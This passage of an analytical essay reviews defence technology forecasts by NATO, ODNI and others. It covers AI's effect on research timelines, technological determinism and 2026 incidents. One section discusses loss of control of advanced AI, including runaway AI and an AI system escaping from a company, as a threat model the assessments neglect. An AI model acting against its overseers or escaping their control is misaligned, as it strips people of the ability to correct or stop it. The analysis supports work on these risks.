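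AI also helps people to invent things in the other two combinations that include it, so the date for another technology can depend on a forecast about AI. This is hard to express in a list with one date per technology. Suppose experts in 2020 expect a new material to mature in 2040, and AI doubles the speed of research on it from 2025. The remaining 15 years of work then take seven and a half, and the material arrives in 2032. If AI speeds up only the half of the work that researchers do on computers, while laboratory tests take as long as before, the remaining work takes about 11 years and the material arrives in 2036.

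NATO's ratings leave this dependence out. Reding and Eaton describe the combinations in prose, but their tables do not show how much help from AI the experts assumed. NATO Allied Command Transformation names its chapter on emerging technology after "The Age of AI", but the text again treats AI as one item in a list with robotics, quantum technology, new materials and others.

It makes sense to list technologies separately because ministries assign budgets and staff by field, and AI will not speed up every field equally. Hypersonic missiles, for example, will still need flight tests, and test ranges can handle only a limited number each year. AI is also not the only technology that supports the rest. Reding and Eaton described only big data and advanced analytics, a field that overlaps with AI, as an "enabling technology" for all the others.

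A list of independent dates for each technology understates AI's effect if AI changes the pace of research in other fields. NATO could keep its tables and ask experts for two dates for each technology, one if research continues at its present pace and one if AI doubles that pace. A field where the two dates are close, perhaps because physical tests are slow, would need less frequent review than one where they are ten years apart.

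### Losing control of advanced AI

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. It differs from misuse, in which the AI does what a hostile user wants, and from overreliance, in which people could overrule the system but don't. The assessments contain much more about misuse and rivalry between states than about loss of control.

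| Assessment | Closest passage to loss of control |
|---|---|
| US Army, 2016 | Some adversaries may give robots complete autonomy |
| ODNI, 2021 | "Runaway AI" in a list of low-probability threats to life on a global scale |
| NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2024 | Fast automated systems without human oversight may trigger a crisis |
| *GST 7*, 2024 | AI that develops itself, mainly as a source of games and virtual worlds |
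| NATO Science & Technology Organization, 2025 | Overreliance on AI in decisions could affect escalation |

Only ODNI clearly describes AI beyond human control, and it does so in one item of a list. NATO Allied Command Transformation gives the fullest account of a related danger, that connected systems may identify an attacker and respond too quickly for leaders to intervene. It includes this among four potential shocks from new technology. Two simple programs with no goals of their own would be enough to cause this if each were set to respond to the other's moves.

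A recent incident came close to this scenario. Torpey reports that an American special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese-flagged ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and that the armed forces nearly boarded the ship. People were involved throughout, so nobody had lost control of the AI. The danger arose because they believed the chatbot's confidently worded error for too long.

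The NATO Science & Technology Organization's 2025 edition devotes six pages to the race for AI and quantum superiority and four to public trust, but barely mentions AGI and does not discuss losing control of it. *GST 7*, also published after ChatGPT's release, has only a few lines on self-developing AI, and they do not address whether people could stop such a system.

The NATO Science & Technology Organization discusses extreme possibilities such as biological weapons as harmful as nuclear ones and homemade bioweapons becoming commonplace, so it could also have given a page to loss of control of AI. That makes it hard to defend the omission by saying the subject is too speculative for a defence report. A better defence is that an alliance of states naturally concentrates on hostile states and groups, because it knows how to deter them. NATO's usual plans don't cover an AI system that escapes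 from a company in a member country.

That lack of plans is a reason to cover the subject. The British Government Office for Science did so in its Take-Off scenario, without having to claim that such an escape was likely. Similarly, *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an essay in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, criticizes NATO for not adequately considering sudden breaks with the past, including artificial superintelligence.

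### The charge of technological determinism

The same essay's broader criticism is that NATO's 2025 edition is technologically deterministic, meaning it assumes that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The essay argues that NATO portrays innovation as an outside force acting on world politics, but that technology actually develops together with culture, politics and institutions.

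The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. It quotes NATO's statement that "critical technology areas will shape the future of geopolitical competition", but omits the second half of the sentence, where NATO adds that competition will also fuel technological development. It also claims that NATO overlooks the need for specialised training in quantum computing, although the NATO Science & Technology Organization calls the recruitment, training and retention of talent "a key battleground" for both AI and quantum technology.

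The NATO Science & Technology Organization discusses politics in many other places. It describes US export controls on semiconductors, the Chinese government's direction of research towards national security, and how relations between governments and industry will help decide the AI race. It also writes that adoption and regulation will determine whether the digital gap between rich and poor countries widens, whereas a strict technological determinist would expect regulation to matter less.

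A narrower, more convincing criticism is that the NATO Science & Technology Organization mostly discusses how politics affects how fast a technology advances and who gets it first, and says much less about how political choices affect what kind of AI companies build. Its chapter on AI and quantum technology also assumes a race. It recommends that allies pool their resources to stay ahead, but does not discuss whether they could agree with China on limits to the military use of AI.

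The events of 2026 support this criticism. Both American parties could buy the same tools for making videos, but Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertisements that Nieman Lab reported on. The difference must come from the groups' decisions, budgets or views of what is acceptable.

The choices behind the Minab strike were more serious. The Pentagon had cut the teams that prevent civilian harm, though nothing about Maven required it to. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing such harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, "so they don't get them". Palantir added a check for outdated intelligence within months of the strike, so the Pentagon could probably have had one before the war if it had asked.
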